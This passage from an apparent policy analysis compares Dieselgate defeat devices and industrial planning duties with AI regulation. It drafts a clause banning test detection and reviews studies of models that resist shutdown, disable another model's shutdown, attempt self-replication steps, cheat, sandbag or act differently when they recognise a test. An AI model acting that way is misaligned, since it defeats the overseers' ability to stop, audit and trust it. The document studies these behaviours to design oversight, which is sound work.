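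The judge dismissed every allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan, and upheld one each against Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Citroën. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) explains that she declined to follow one of the 2022 European rulings, which she thought rested on a factual error by the Austrian court that referred the case. She also expected attempts to appeal.

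The two courts started from different ideas of what the emissions limit covered. The parties in London agreed that the cars did not have to meet the limit outside the official test. The European court held that cars must meet it even when the temperature is well below 15°C. If a limit applies only inside the test, only cheating the test can be wrong, but if it applies everywhere, poor performance on the road is itself wrong, and cheating is one way to end up with it.

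The claimants also had trouble proving their case. The High Court required them to prove that a device made the controls less effective, held that desktop analysis would usually be insufficient, and found none of the testing approaches entirely satisfactory. American regulators are in a stronger position because, under the federal rules in the eCFR, a manufacturer whose design is under EPA investigation must show that it does not weaken the controls outside the test, unless an exception applies.

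An alignment statute would have the same ambiguity if it banned "evading" an evaluation without saying whether evasion requires a purpose. The EU's rule for heavy vehicles, in *Article 3 Definitions*, is less ambiguous. It defines a "defeat strategy" as one that reduces the effectiveness of emission controls in normal operation or outside the approval test, and it does not require the vehicle to sense anything.

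### Repairing the test

The EU's main fix was to add an on-road test, Real Driving Emissions, to the laboratory one. The car carries a portable analyser on public roads, where traffic, weather and hills vary from one drive to the next. Volkswagen's American settlement also required it to test its cars this way.

American rules allow the EPA to test with any driving cycle that resembles normal use, so a manufacturer cannot write software for one known sequence and be confident of passing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), manufacturers already bore the burden of proof before the scandal. The EPA added systematic screening in September 2015, which suggests that its power to vary the test had done little without routine use.

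European officials also drafted rules that would require manufacturers to document all their emission control strategies and to give approval authorities access to vehicle software. Muncrief and colleagues welcomed both changes but noted that neither specified how an authority should decide whether to accept a claimed exception. They wanted manufacturers to prove to independent experts, before approval, that no alternative to the device existed.

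On-road emissions from new diesel cars fell after these changes. The ICCT analysed 1,400 tests that governments had run under controlled conditions. It found "suspicious" NOx levels, which it considered a sign of a likely defeat device, in 85% of tests on Euro 5 cars and 77% of tests on cars that met the later Euro 6 standard but predated the road test. TU Dresden (2025) concluded from roadside measurements taken across Europe between 2013 and 2023 that real-driving tests finally brought diesel NOx emissions into line with requirements.

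New hardware and bad publicity may have contributed to the improvement. A change in the limit cannot explain it, because the Euro 6 limit stayed at 80 milligrams per kilometre when the road test was introduced.

Cars already on the road improved less. Grange, Farren and colleagues (2020), in *Post-Dieselgate*, studied Volkswagen's voluntary repairs using 23,000 roadside measurements in the United Kingdom. NOx emissions fell by 30% in cars with 2.0-litre engines, which received only new software, and by 36% in cars with 1.6-litre engines, which also had a simple part fitted.

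When the on-road test began, a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit and still pass, according to Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental campaign group. Concawe (2020), an oil-industry research body, found that the test covered much of normal European driving but that extreme speeds, congestion and cold could still challenge cars that had passed. A manufacturer can therefore still tune a car to the test's boundaries, although these are much wider than the laboratory test's.

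### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

A developer that knows an AI test in advance can tune a model to pass it, for example by training it on the published tasks. An outside auditor who reruns the same tasks will get the same good score. Varying the tasks would help, and so would checking how the model behaves in ordinary use, much as a portable analyser measures a car's emissions on the road.

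Proving that someone cheated is much harder with AI. Volkswagen's engineers wrote code with two modes, held meetings about it and left documents, although employees destroyed some. Investigators could find a person who had decided that cars should behave differently in tests. An AI model may learn to recognise a test from patterns in its training data, without anyone deciding that it should and without a line of code that shows it. Models already identify some evaluation prompts as tests, as a later section discusses. Under the High Court's approach, a developer could argue that cheating was not its purpose, but its intention would not matter under a rule based on effects.

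Measuring the gap also takes more data for an AI model than for a car. A car emits NOx on every kilometre, so three cars were enough to reveal a large discrepancy, but an AI model may misbehave only rarely. Suppose Teal falsifies its log in 0.8% of test jobs, as in the original 500-task test, and in 2.4% of real ones. An auditor would need about 1,000 jobs from each setting for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates were one and three in 10,000, the auditor would need about 78,000 from each.

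A model may also respond to signs of a test that nobody thought to vary. Volkswagen's software relied on a short list of signals, which did not include the presence of an analyser in the boot. A language model can respond to anything in the material it processes, including an auditor's phrasing or an unusually tidy set of files. Auditors can avoid this problem by examining records of ordinary jobs afterwards, because those jobs were not staged as tests.

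### A draft ban on test detection

The clause below is the author's own and combines a ban based on purpose, a disclosure duty like the American one, and a duty to repair based on effect.

> *Draft clause on test detection*
>
> (1) A developer shall not build, train or instruct a model, or software that runs with it, to behave more safely when there are signs of a test than in ordinary use.
>
> (2) A developer shall give the regulator a list of every difference between the system it tested and the system it released, with a reason for each.
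>
> (3) An auditor shall compare a sample of ordinary jobs with replays of them in the test environment. If the model breaks a limit in the developer's framework at least twice as often in the ordinary jobs as in the replays, the developer shall correct the fault or restrict the model, even if nobody intended the difference.

The auditor replays the same jobs because a developer could otherwise hide the gap. If Wexcombe filled its tests with extreme provocations, Teal would break limits so often in testing that ordinary use would always look better. Without the replay, a real job harder than any test could also create a gap even if Teal did not recognise tests.

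| Case | Purpose ban | Disclosure duty | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wexcombe switches on an extra monitor for requests from the regulator's account | Breach | Breach if Wexcombe leaves it off the list | Applies if the gap is large enough |
| Wexcombe trains Teal on the published test tasks | Probably no breach | Nothing to list | Applies only if the replays include those tasks |
| Teal learns to recognise tests without anyone intending it | No breach | Nothing to list | Applies if the gap is large enough |
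| Wexcombe tests Teal with few tools and releases it with many | No breach unless Wexcombe did this to make tests look safer | Wexcombe must list the difference | Applies if the replays use the restricted tools |
| Teal tries to copy itself once in 100,000 ordinary jobs | No breach | Nothing to list | Almost certainly missed |

Breaches of the purpose ban are the easiest to prove, because a monitor that behaves differently depending on who is asking leaves evidence in code or settings. But the ban probably doesn't cover training on published tasks, since Teal would be responding to familiar problems and not to signs of a test. Replaying ordinary jobs would not reveal that training either. The better remedy is to keep some tasks secret and replace them often.

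The duty to repair covers the case that most worries alignment researchers, in which a model learns to recognise tests although nobody meant it to. The duty works only if Teal identifies the replay as a test and the ordinary job as real work. If Teal cannot tell them apart, it will behave the same in both and the auditor will find no gap, but the developer's tests will then at least be informative about how Teal behaves at work. It would be a bigger problem if Teal mistook some ordinary jobs for tests and behaved well in those too, because the gap would then look smaller than it is.

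The auditor would also need access to customers' records. A hospital might refuse to let anyone replay jobs that involved patient data, and a developer that publishes a model's weights would have no records of how other people use it. A statute could require large customers to keep logs for auditors to sample, with some loss of privacy. It would also need to exempt models that researchers deliberately train to behave differently under test and never release.

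Developers would probably ask for an exception like the one for engine protection. Wexcombe might say that the monitor it used in testing slowed the service too much for customers, or that switching it off protected their privacy. The European court's conditions would be a reasonable starting point. Under them, Wexcombe would have to show that someone was in immediate danger and that there was no alternative. Even then, it could not switch the monitor off for most jobs. The slow-service argument would fail all three conditions if Wexcombe had switched the monitor off for every customer.

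The clause does little to prevent self-copying, because a model could already have copied itself by the time an auditor compared rates. Limits on the computers and files a model can reach are better suited to preventing it, since they apply whether or not the model has recognised a test.

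## What planning duties achieved in other industries

Volkswagen's engineers cheated on a rule about results, whereas SB 53 and the other frontier AI laws mostly require a company to write a plan and follow it. Governments have imposed such duties on factories, food processors, chemical plants and mines for decades, but researchers have measured the effects in only a few of these fields. The best evidence concerns pollution, because factories emit chemicals every day in amounts that can be measured.

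### Factories that had to plan

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tested whether planning laws for toxic chemicals worked by comparing plants in the fourteen American states that adopted them with plants in other states. The laws required each plant to review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. In data on just over 31,000 plants, those covered by a planning law made larger cuts in the weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means changing production so that it creates less toxic waste.

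Comparing states with and without a planning law gives stronger evidence than comparing plants before and after the law, because a national change, such as cheaper clean technology, would affect plants in every state. But a state that passes a planning law may also be tightening other controls, which would make the law look more effective than it was.

State planning programmes moderately reduced toxic releases. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper that followed nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years, estimated a reduction of 11 to 15%. Another Brandeis paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, estimated a reduction of 24% in states that adopted such programmes early and 5% in states that adopted them late. The early states may have been more enthusiastic, or their factories may have had easier cuts left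 to make. Technical help and outreach to factories worked best.

A 16-year average doesn't show how long the gains lasted. A factory might find its cheapest improvements in its first plan and very little in its fifth, and by then the duty would produce mainly paperwork. The figures also depend on what the factories reported. Closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports, since a plant that had been under-reporting might correct its numbers. Counts of AI incidents will have the same ambiguity, because a rise could come from worse models or from better logging.

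The firm's attitude matters too. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School and Jodi Short of Georgetown University studied an Environmental Protection Agency programme in which facilities committed to police themselves. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this improvement among facilities with clean compliance records, but no evidence of it among those with poor records.

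### Food, chemicals and offshore oil

American rules requiring food firms to plan their own controls against contamination date from 1995 for seafood, 1996 for meat and 2001 for juice. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett that found that foodborne illness decreased after firms had to plan this way. They add that good results from such rules are "never guaranteed". Illness is a rougher measure than pounds of chemicals, since many people with food poisoning never see a doctor.

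Two federal rules, issued in 1992 and 1996, require facilities that hold large quantities of hazardous chemicals to assess their risks and to write and keep improving procedures to prevent accidents. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, regulators began requiring offshore oil operators to have safety management systems. There appears to be no estimate comparable to Bennear's of how many accidents either set of rules prevented.

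Such an estimate is very hard to produce when accidents are rare. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a 1-in-500 chance of a serious accident every year, and a new rule halves that chance. The industry would have about 20 accidents in the decade before the rule and 10 in the decade after. If the rule did nothing, chance would still produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. A legislature that wanted to know whether its planning duty had prevented AI catastrophes would have to wait far longer for an answer, because there are fewer companies and, hopefully, fewer accidents.

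### Thirteen mines

Averages don't show what happens inside a firm, and the most detailed evidence on that comes from Australian mining. For *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) visited 13 mines belonging to two companies, which they call Minerals Inc and Coal Company. They spent two days at each mine, interviewed 151 managers and workers in total, and also spoke to 12 people in corporate management.

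Minerals Inc had introduced common safety standards at all its mines about seven years earlier, along with company-wide audits, an electronic incident database and a programme in which people observed each other's safety behaviour. Its overall record improved. But when Gunningham and Sinclair ranked five of its mines on injury statistics and audit scores from the past five years, the worst mine performed twice as badly as the best. The gap was about the same at Coal Company, which had long let its mines run their own safety systems and was only starting to impose common standards.

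At the weaker mines, the system had become paperwork. One mine required workers to write a safety analysis on a card at the start of each shift and before each new job. Miners readily admitted that they often took a week's worth of cards home and filled them in in advance. An auditor who only counted cards would have found good compliance. Elsewhere, workers did not report incidents for fear of being blamed, and middle managers let overdue safety repairs pile up.

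Gunningham and Sinclair traced the difference mainly to trust between workers and managers. The mining industry had a long history of strikes, lockouts and fatal disasters, and workers at the low-ranked mines assumed that any new safety scheme was there to protect management. The whole system also depended on deputies, the lowest level of supervisors, because underground crews rarely saw anyone more senior. But the deputies had come up from the crews and did not want to police their friends, and several said their superiors had humiliated them for putting safety ahead of production.

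Managers at the best mines answered complaints promptly and explained their decisions, even when they decided to do nothing. They trained deputies and backed the deputies' decisions. One manager shut down the whole mine, at great expense, to fix a safety problem. At another mine, the observation programme that workers elsewhere resented succeeded because an influential group of miners had joined early and regarded it as their own.

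The study covered only 13 mines, and the companies helped to choose them. Causation may also run both ways, because workers at a mine with few injuries have less reason to distrust their managers. Gunningham and Sinclair considered the objection that the system was good but the companies had implemented it badly. They accepted this in part for Coal Company, where one corporate leader admitted losing interest when he read safety charts. They rejected it for Minerals Inc, which had a competent head office and had invested heavily.

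Some earlier studies of management systems, mostly voluntary environmental ones, found improvement, while others did not. A firm may adopt a system for its reputation, and a firm that performs well might have done so without one. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares the system to a word processor, which does not make someone a good novelist. Compulsory planning seems to have the clearest effects, which is an argument for putting AI planning duties into law instead of relying on pledges.

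Tougher inspection does not necessarily end paper compliance. After a mining disaster, politicians pressed inspectors in New South Wales to replace advice and persuasion with a much tougher approach based on deterrence. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the role of trust*, concluded from their fieldwork that advice and persuasion could lead to regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, but that deterrence could be just as counterproductive.

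### Auditors paid by the audited

If inspectors cannot visit often enough, a law can require firms to hire outside auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat has done this since 1996 for factories that could pollute heavily. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study, done with the state's pollution regulator, of whether the auditors told the truth and whether different incentives would change their reports.

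Under the original scheme, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, roughly $480 at the time, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them, and the industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them.

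Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a reformed system for the audit years 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About $480 on average | About $900, fixed in advance |
| Checks on the auditor | Little oversight | Engineers from independent colleges re-measured 20% of readings, unannounced |
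| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on accuracy |

Near the end, the researchers also sent engineers to re-measure pollution at some plants in the ordinary system, without warning their auditors. In that group, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the reformed system, the share of false readings fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

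Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, apparently because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to punish the violations they revealed.

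The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, although the bonus for accuracy seems to have helped on its own. It also cannot show whether the gains would last for ten years. In a typical year, roughly 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit, although the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity for that. Some claimed that the requirement did not apply to them.

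The failure of Gujarat's old safeguards may be the most useful finding for a drafter. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer choose its auditor, and its main threat against a lax verifier is the loss of a licence. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar threat and mostly ignored it, because nobody was re-measuring their work and they had little reason to fear it.

Re-measurement need not be expensive. Suppose an evaluator reports results from 50 tests of Wexcombe's agent Teal, and a second team reruns ten of the tests, chosen at random. If the evaluator invented ten of the 50 results, there is only about an 8% chance that the sample includes none of the invented ones.

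### Which conditions AI developers meet

The planning duties backed by good evidence addressed harms that people could count. People can also count false reports by coding agents, but not hidden objectives or self-copying, so a legislature may have to keep a planning duty aimed at the latter two for decades without knowing whether it works.

Rules about results would have the same problem. New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with performance standards, and builders began to use new, cheaper materials. According to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), nobody had enough experience to know whether the materials would keep water out. The materials leaked, and several thousand buildings turned out to be at risk of collapse. Under a ban on hidden objectives, a breach would likewise be discovered only after the damage had begun.

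When a harm is rare, an auditor can count the small failures that come before large ones, such as the overdue repairs at the weaker mines. At Wexcombe, these might be monitoring alerts that nobody answered within the deadline, or known faults that remained after two releases. The counts are easy to check, but a manager could lower them by closing alerts unread, so the auditor should reopen a sample of closed alerts.

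AI regulation would only partly meet the condition of capable inspection. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, whereas an AI regulator would oversee a handful of companies and could learn each one well. That closeness also makes capture more likely. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* describes the "revolving door", the movement of people between an agency and the firms it regulates. Recruits from industry may sympathise with it, and staff who hope to work there may avoid being strict. An AI regulator would have to recruit from a small pool of specialists, many of whom have worked for a developer or would like to.

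The engineers who re-measured pollution in Gujarat came from colleges that could never audit those plants, so they had no future customers to please. University laboratories or a government institute could do the same for AI by rerunning evaluations. This would catch a dishonest evaluator but not a model that recognises tests, just as repeating the official emissions test would not have caught Volkswagen. Some of the sample should therefore come from records of the model's ordinary work.

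Whether AI developers want to comply is harder to judge. Coglianese and Nash describe research on pulp and paper mills in four countries by Robert Kagan and his collaborators, who sorted firms by management style, from "true believers" who went beyond the law to "environmental laggards" who resisted even basic duties. Several frontier developers present themselves as true believers, and some have proposed stricter rules than the law requires. The record at Minerals Inc suggests that sincerity at head office is not enough. Engineers and team leaders working to a release date would carry out an AI safety plan, and like the deputies, they may fear the consequences of stopping work.

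AI may also make paper compliance much easier than it was for the miners, who had to spend an evening filling in their cards. Suppose Wexcombe's framework requires an engineer to write a risk assessment before giving Teal any job with access to customers' systems. The engineers are busy, so they ask Teal to draft the assessments, which they then sign. At the end of the year Wexcombe has 2,000 well-written assessments, each dated before its job.

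An auditor could ask ten engineers to explain, without notes, the main risk in an assessment they had signed, and could look for assessments that led somebody to change or cancel a job. If none of the 2,000 assessments did, the jobs may all have been safe, but more likely nobody used the assessments to decide anything. Wexcombe might respond by recording every step its engineers take, though the mining study suggests that close surveillance of staff causes resentment and more form-filling. It would be better to require assessments only for the riskiest jobs and to reward engineers who stop a job.

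## What experiments on AI models can show about compliance

An auditor who distrusts Wexcombe's signed risk assessments could test Teal directly by ordering it to stop or checking its reports against its logs. Researchers have run many such tests on real models and found some that ignore stop requests, some that conceal what they have done, and others that can carry out some of the steps needed to copy themselves.

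Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 on whether each measured what it claimed to, covered the whole behaviour, and would carry over to real use. No study got the top rating for carrying over to real use. They think responsible experiments on the most dangerous behaviours may never get that rating, because nobody can let a model escape to find out whether it would.

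### Shutdown resistance

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (October 2026) describe a way to turn any record of an AI agent at work into a shutdown test by inserting a stop request partway through and seeing how a model responds. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on 50 recorded sessions in which real developers worked with a coding agent. They used six wordings of the request and ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 runs. Before deciding how to respond, a model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator.

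Any refusal, postponement or attempt to carry on working counted as non-compliance. The overall rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developer sessions. The researchers also ran a smaller version of the benchmark tests without the signature check. They also planted stop requests, which the agent was supposed to ignore, in files and query results that it read during a task.

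| Model | Ignored request, Terminal-Bench 2, signature check | Ignored request, Terminal-Bench 2, no check | Ignored request, developer sessions, signature check | Stopped for a planted request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 |
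| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, almost always stopped when it could check the source of a stop request, but ignored nearly a quarter of requests when it could not. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests. A statute that penalised every ignored stop command would favour models that anyone could stop by hiding a sentence in a file. The draft definition of a shutdown incident in an earlier section avoids this by counting only commands that a listed person gives through a designated channel. A signature check is one way to enforce that limit.

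The clearest breaches in the experiment were the runs in which a model kept working after the check had confirmed that the request to stop was genuine. These made up 61% of the non-compliance in the developer sessions, or about 180 of 21,000 runs. An auditor would still have to read them individually, because in nearly a fifth of all non-compliant responses in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

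Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. A model that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. The harness also blocked the commands that models proposed, so a model's decision to stop does not show that a running system would have shut down.

### Why models carry on

Earlier experiments by Palisade Research led to a dispute about why models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how the researchers gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With the strongest wording, which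 put shutdown above "literally any other instruction", Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the models also resisted more when the researchers moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that normally rank above a user's. The presence of a duty to stop in a model's standing instructions is therefore poor evidence that the model will obey it.

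Google DeepMind researchers replied that conflicting orders had confused the models. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than an immediate shutdown as non-compliance.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
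| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The clarified instructions also brought o3 and o4-mini to full compliance over 500 runs. Moving the shutdown request to the end of the task, when nothing was left to finish, had the same effect. In many of the runs where Gemini did not comply, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiment gives little evidence about a drive for self-preservation and more about accidents caused by unclear instructions. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere.

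A commenter on their post objected that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task already follows the reasoning that worries safety researchers, because being switched off interferes with almost any goal. Clearer instructions can suppress one instance of resistance without removing that reasoning. Both sides can accept the data, since they mostly disagree about how more capable models would behave.

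The dispute matters most where a legal definition is met only if the model has an unintended goal, as in one clause of the Kill Switch Act. The DeepMind explanation would be a good defence under that clause, because the model was pursuing the goal its user set.

The experiments also show how a developer could easily get a clean result by testing with unusually explicit instructions that customers never use. An auditor should take the instructions from real deployments and report their wording along with the rate.

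Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if the two had a history of good interactions, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). It did so even though the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task. A DeepMind team had found that self-preserving sabotage almost disappeared without such language, which companies rarely use in practice. A ban on a model resisting "its own" shutdown would not cover protecting another model. The Kill Switch Act would, because its sabotage clause applies to an instruction to shut down any system.

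### Self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 20 tasks that test skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. They include obtaining model weights, buying computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

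AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a model outside the laboratory would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The best models were good at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running.

A model's success rates on separate tasks can be a misleading guide to how often it would complete the whole sequence. Suppose a model needs four steps and succeeds at each 60% of the time. With one attempt at each step, it completes the sequence 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time. With up to five attempts at each, its chance of success rises to 99% per step and 96% for the whole sequence. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts would not be, and a bank or cloud provider might notice repeated failures. An auditor would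 therefore need to know how many attempts the model had, as well as its headline success rate.

The evidence on self-replication remains mixed. Uuk and colleagues rated it "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results, and neither showed a model replicating over time without human help. The newer *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports chains of self-replication across widely separated locations. It distinguishes agents that people deploy to copy themselves from agents that do so on their own initiative.

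Most of these tests measure ability, because the researchers ask the model to do the task. They can help show whether a capability trigger has been met, such as the one for Wexcombe's duty to move Teal's weights, but not whether a model has broken a ban. For that, an auditor needs a test in which nobody asks the model to copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a closer design, in which agents keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. AISI reported no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously in the period it covered, which ended in October 2025.

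### Deception

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was measuring the model's software skills, not its honesty, but detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. From its own observations and incidents that OpenAI shared, METR concluded that the model had overt faults, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour.

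The cheating would probably not count as deception under SB 53, because METR is not the developer, or under the Kill Switch Act, because it happened in structured testing.

METR found it reassuring that these faults were easy to see, since worse ones would then probably show up too. It would be more worried if future models displayed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them. A regulator that counted detected deceptions each year could therefore misread a falling number. To interpret it, the regulator would need to know whether the developer had trained the model against signs of misbehaviour in its written reasoning, since this can teach a model to leave those signs out.

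A 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI examined covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning to remove passages in which a model considered that it might be in a test, covert behaviour increased (Hobbhahn, 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). It decreased when they inserted such passages. The same model therefore looked more honest when it suspected a test.

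Older experiments also show deception, usually in artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues had seven assessments of strategic deception, more evidence than for any other property, but rated it only "weakly plausible". They could not tell whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching a pattern in an unusual prompt. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results.

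AISI looked for sandbagging, a kind of deception in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Models could sandbag when researchers asked them to. An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts of ordinary test runs and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, however, models noticed they were being evaluated and behaved differently.

### Evaluation awareness

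Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or examining its internal activity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that frontier models score well above chance when asked. It also notes that developers' system cards typically report a count that another model makes from the reasoning.

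These counts have risen in some models. Hobbhahn reported rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These figures come from different models, so they do not measure growth within one training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) followed one family, the openly published Olmo 3 models, through its training stages. In the larger model, the share of outputs with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% before fine-tuning to 6.1% at the last stage, though nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous.

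A model can also represent the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues built a simple classifier from the internal activity of six open models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, it identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of test awareness, and the internal and written measures barely agreed on individual prompts. An auditor who reads only the reasoning will therefore miss some test awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) accordingly treats counts from written reasoning as a lower bound.

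It is harder to tell how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's expressed awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* describes another study in which about 3–6% of runs mentioned a possible test. Those runs refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often.

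These effects are modest on average. If a model mentions a test in 6% of runs and refuses 18 percentage points more often in those runs, its overall refusal rate rises by only about one point. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites a 2026 study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open models' answers. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's broader ability to know and use facts about its own circumstances, as "weakly implausible" in models up to mid-2025. The average matters less to an auditor, though, if the awareness is concentrated in the scenarios meant to detect serious misbehaviour.

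Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, report that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable. A developer in that position could still meet a duty to carry out and publish an assessment by publishing the evaluator's refusal. Under a safety-case duty, the refusal would leave a gap in the evidence and give the regulator a reason to reject the case.

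Models may be less likely to recognize tests based on real work. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each shutdown transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 and 0.98. The developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave a separate set of genuine transcripts. These results support using replays of ordinary jobs, as the draft ban on test detection would require. However, the models under test may notice different clues than the judges did.

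### What a clean result rules out

Four of the models that Biyani and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had no violations in 3,000 runs based on developer sessions. By the 3/*n* rule from the insurance example, if the runs were independent, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. At a million runs a day, there could still be up to about 1,000 violations a day. Ruling out more than one a day with the same confidence would take about three million runs without a violation.

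Those 3,000 runs were not independent, because they came from only 50 sessions, with 60 variations on each. Runs from the same session share code, developer and task, so a model that stops in one may well stop in the rest. At the extreme, if every variation on a session gives the same result, the experiment has only 50 independent observations, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. The right figure lies between 0.1% and 5.8%, which is why the researchers resampled whole tasks to calculate their margins of error. An auditor should count the distinct situations in a test as well as the runs.

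Imperfect detection also raises the limit. If a monitor catches only a fraction *s* of violations, the limit is about 3/(*n* × *s*). For AISI's 2,700 transcripts, the limit on the rate of sandbagging would be 0.11% with a perfect monitor and 1.1% with one that caught one case in ten. AISI found that its monitors became less accurate on more complex tasks, so they might catch the smallest fraction of cases where sandbagging matters most.

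All these limits assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose Fable 5 received a million stop requests a day, and 2% of them came with no way to check the sender. If it ignored 23% of those, as it did on Terminal-Bench 2, it would ignore 4,600 a day, more than four times the number that the clean result seemed to allow. The clean result would still be correct for the requests it covered. Before relying on the limit, an auditor would need records of the kinds of request that customers send.

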